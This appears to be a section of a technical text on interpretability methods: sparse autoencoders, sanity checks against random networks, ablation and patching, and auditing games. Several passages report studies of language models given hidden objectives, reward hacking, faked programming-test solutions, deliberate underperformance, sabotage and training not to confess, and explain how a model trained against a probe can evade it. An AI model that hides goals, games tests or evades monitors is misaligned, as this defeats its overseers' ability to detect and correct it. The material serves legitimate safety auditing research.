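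## Testing which features a network has and uses

Probes and similarity scores treat a representation as a whole. A designer may also want to know which individual features a network has learned, and which of them it uses to produce its output. Checking that the output is correct for every possible input can't answer either question.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so a person can see how the network builds the final one.

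One of these networks, which outputs a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 variants at a time, with no fixed target. An evolutionary algorithm changed both the weights and the wiring between generations. The researchers converted this network into ordinary layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, 12 layers show irregular patches, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

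Changing one weight at a time also shows the difference between the two networks. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, while changing a weight in the copy produces meaningless distortions.

Two networks can give the same outputs but respond differently to further training because they use different features. Suppose networks A and B both output 2|x|, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Network A has one hidden neuron that computes |x|, with an output weight of 2. Network B has one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones, each with an output weight of 2. If further training on positive inputs raises the output weight of the neuron active on those inputs to 3, network A outputs 3|x| everywhere, while network B still outputs 2|x| for negative inputs. Kumar and colleagues call a representation like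 network B's *fractured*, because it handles one concept in disconnected pieces.

The researchers checked whether the copy contains the same tidy features in a rotated form by looking along the principal components of each layer's activity and by changing the weights in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised. But the study covers only a few pictures, and the evolved networks differed in more than their lack of a fixed target, since people selected them and evolution could rewire them. The experiment shows that identical behaviour can come from very different internals, but it doesn't show which kind a local rule would produce.

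### Splitting activity into features

People can't inspect a large network one neuron at a time in this way, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the layer's activity and using only a few features at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, separate network that tries to recover those directions. It works like this:

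1. Run the original network on many inputs and record a layer's activity h each time.
2. Convert each record into a longer list of numbers, z = f(Wₑh + bₑ), where f sets negative values to zero. The list may be 32 times as long as h. Each position in it is one candidate feature.
3. Reconstruct the activity as ĥ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature.
4. Adjust all these weights to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. (A common variant, TopK, simply keeps the k largest values.)
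5. To label a feature, collect the inputs that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict which other inputs activate the feature.

For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), as long as only one is active at a time. If the layer's activity is (−1, 1.73), its dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves (0, 2, 0), which identifies the second feature as the active one, even though both neurons were active.

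The method needs only recorded activity, so it also works on a network that learned by local rules and has no output. The method trains an autoencoder with backpropagation, but this doesn't change the network under study.

### When an untrained network looks interpretable

Sensible labels for a network's features are weak evidence that it learned them if an untrained network would yield similar labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to randomly weighted versions of the same models. In many settings, the feature descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, and reconstruction quality was also similar. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence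 of every word with fresh random numbers.

This is probably because text is already sparse. Any given word is usually absent, and a random network preserves that pattern. Many features of the random models responded to only one or a few words, so a description such as "the word *lion*" can be accurate without being evidence of learning. A simple measure of how many different words activate a feature did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. It increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

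The scores are sometimes more informative. They separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and earlier researchers who studied chess-playing models found considerably more structure in trained models than in random ones. Still, a good average score alone is not enough to conclude that the features come from learning.

The autoencoder needs a similar check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of their autoencoders at random values, or kept the feature directions close to a random start. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. When single features had to identify known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Not every restricted version was purely random, since one restriction let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Still, standard scores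 that change so little under these restrictions are a poor guide to whether the directions are right.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested captured about 71 percent of the variation in activity. The best recovered 43 percent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder's failure to find a rare feature is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

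### Features that depend on the autoencoder

The number of features an autoencoder can learn also affects which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with just one.

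The penalty on activity is lower for the larger list. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and both have strength 1, the six-feature code has a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activity with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is only 1.41. A designer looking for "square" in the larger autoencoder would find only three kinds of square, even though the network represents shape and a linear probe would show it.

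Leask and colleagues found such combinations in real language models. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders also learned some features that smaller ones lacked, so neither size gave a definitive list.

Even at a fixed size, the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. The two shared 30 percent of about 131,000 features on a model with 8 billion parameters, and 42 percent on a much smaller model. Some of the features that appeared in only one run had accurate descriptions, so a single run can miss interpretable features.

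A larger experiment suggests that the missing features matter less than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, though these autoencoders were smaller, which tends to increase overlap, and the matching rule was looser. Removing features that recurred in nearly every run damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many features that hardly ever recurred. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments.

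The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same directions each time, so they weren't pure noise. As in the rotation problem with brightness and shape, when a feature fails to reappear, its information may still be there, divided up along different axes.

These results call for several controls:

- Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones.
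- Compare the autoencoder with one whose directions are frozen at random.
- Use several sizes and starting points, and check whether whole groups of features span the same directions.
- Measure how varied the inputs are that activate each feature.
- If one particular property matters, train a probe for it as well, with the controls for probes.

### Testing whether a network uses a feature

Even a feature that passes all these checks may have no effect on the network's output. To test whether it does, researchers *intervene* by changing the feature while the network is running and measuring how the output changes. *Ablation* removes the feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. *Patching* replaces its value with one from a different input. Researchers can also add some amount of the feature, which many call steering, though here it is used as a test.

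Suppose two networks each have one hidden neuron that encodes brightness b and another that encodes shape s, which is 1 for round objects and −1 for square ones. The first network outputs b, and the second outputs b + 3s. A probe would decode shape from both hidden layers with perfect accuracy. The table shows how each network responds to a square object with brightness 0.5.

| Intervention on the shape neuron | Output b | Output b + 3s |
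|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Ablate it (set it to 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch in the value from a round object | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Add 3 to it | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Only the second network uses shape. In the last row, adding 3 gives the shape neuron a value of 2, which no real picture would produce, so the result may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

Interventions can miss a feature that the network uses. If two neurons both encode shape and the answer depends on the sign of their sum, ablating just one of them can leave the answer unchanged. In language models, later parts can also partly compensate for an ablated one, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this with the zebra finch, whose singing is disrupted at once when one of its song regions is briefly silenced but recovers after permanent damage. A network whose local learning rule is still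 running might recover too, so experimenters should freeze its weights before they intervene.

A successful intervention shows that a part matters but not what it computes, as Hu and colleagues point out. It also doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the network's own units. When Korznikov and colleagues used features to make targeted edits to a model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

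Edits may also fail to carry over to new settings. Anthropic reported that increasing a "transit infrastructure" feature in its Claude model to five times its maximum changed the model's advice on reaching a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced the basic effect in an open model but found that it depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

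### Networks without an output

All of these interventions need some behaviour to measure. For a stack of Hebbian layers, the designer must first attach a readout or an agent, so the result depends on the attachment as well as the layers, as with probe accuracy. In the hidden layer with one neuron for brightness and one for shape, ablating the shape neuron ruins the answers of a readout trained to name the shape but has no effect on one trained to estimate brightness. Neither result shows whether the layer "uses" shape, because the layer on its own doesn't do anything with it.

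If the network has several layers, an experimenter can also ablate a feature in one layer and see whether the next layer's activity changes or its local loss rises. Either result would show that the next layer depends on the feature. It wouldn't show what the feature will do once someone connects the network to a robot or a chatbot, so the designer would have to repeat the test on the finished system.

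### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can also test these methods by planting something in a network and seeing whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of *reward hacking* (scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. In another such test, auditors without access to the models' internals failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

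Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used AI agents instead, in the game that Marks and colleagues had designed. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so these figures may overstate how well the agents perform.

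AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a language model, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per investigation, and succeeded if at least one was correct.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
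|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers that the tool began for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat. None of the three techniques needs access to the model's internals.

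The usefulness of internal tools depended on how the researchers trained the target model. For models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The agent was part of the problem: in one case, an autoencoder correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent never worked out that the model was faking solutions to programming tests. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

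In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled more tightly for what an auditor could learn by asking the models. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor received ten decisions and had to predict others, which it could do correctly about half the time by guessing.

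| What the auditor received besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own words | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient-based scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Autoencoder features mostly reflected what was in the input, whether or not the model's rule used it. Gradient-based scores estimate how much each fact influences the decision. An engineer could compute these gradients through a locally trained network after training, if its neurons have smooth activation functions and it has an output to explain.

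The way researchers plant an answer in a test model can distort these comparisons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that many of the models from *Pando* had become worse at ordinary conversation and reasoned in unnatural ways. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The *logit lens*, a tool that applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability, so a damaged test model can make a tool look worse than it is.

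In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models to a person and an auditing agent, who caught all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms about the two harmless models. The sample was small, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

All of these tests used conventional language models, and no equivalent appears to have been published for a network trained by local rules. One would be fairly easy to build. For example, an experimenter could train one forward-forward network with blank negatives and another with wrong labels, then ask auditors which had learned to rely on brightness. In simple cases the experimenter could derive the right answer mathematically from the training rule and check the auditors' answers exactly. Until someone runs such tests, we can't infer from the success rates above how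 well auditors would do on these networks.

### Checks that expire

Companies usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so checks made before release still apply afterward. Many local learning rules are attractive because they can keep changing the weights after release, but if they do, the earlier checks may no longer apply.

The neuron that learned shape under constant lighting, for example, drifts back to brightness once the lighting varies again. Suppose an inspector labels the neuron "shape" after finding weights of 0.05 on brightness and 0.999 on shape. With the original variances and a learning rate of 0.01, Oja's rule multiplies the ratio of the brightness weight to the shape weight by about 1.03 per step on average. After 100 steps the weights are about equal, and after 200 the neuron responds almost entirely to brightness, so the label is no longer correct.

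The designer can either freeze the weights, which ends continual learning, or repeat the checks. A fixed set of test pictures would reveal this drift quickly. It would be less useful if the network had started to respond to something that none of the pictures contained.

### Using interpretability to guide training

At present, developers choose the data and the objective, train the model, test it, and try again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." If researchers can see what a network is learning, they could also use that information to correct the learning while it happens, as Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

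Goodfire gives the example of a model learning from arithmetic lessons written in pirate speech. By comparing the gradient with the directions of an autoencoder's features, engineers can estimate how much the update would strengthen arithmetic and how much it would strengthen talking like a pirate. They could then block the pirate speech part of the update and keep the rest. Goodfire imagines a language model doing this for every example, guided by written principles, which might also address Byrnes's worry that people are too slow to grade an AI's thoughts.

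The main objection is that a check can lose its value once training rewards passing it. Suppose one hidden neuron carries brightness, a second is idle, and a probe reads the first. If training penalises the probe's output but brightness still helps with the task, the network can move brightness to the second neuron. The probe then reads zero, although the network still uses brightness as before. Goodfire concedes that simple versions of training against a probe fail, and that deleting a direction from the gradient also fails because the model finds another way to learn the concept. A locally trained block with its own loss would face the same pressure whenever that loss rewarded the unwanted feature.

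Goodfire replies that better designs can avoid this. In its work on reducing false statements by language models, a probe supplies the reward but reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can't evade the probe by changing its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that the method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements when it read the trained model itself. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour and comes from a company with a stake in the outcome. The model being trained can still change the text it writes, so it might learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses.

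Another objection is that developers also want interpretability as an independent final test, and a tool used in training can't easily serve as that test too. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as autoencoders, during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the test. It acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that the separation depends on how much the tools differ. If both sets of tools rely on features being directions in a layer's activity, both could miss something the network has learned to store in another form.
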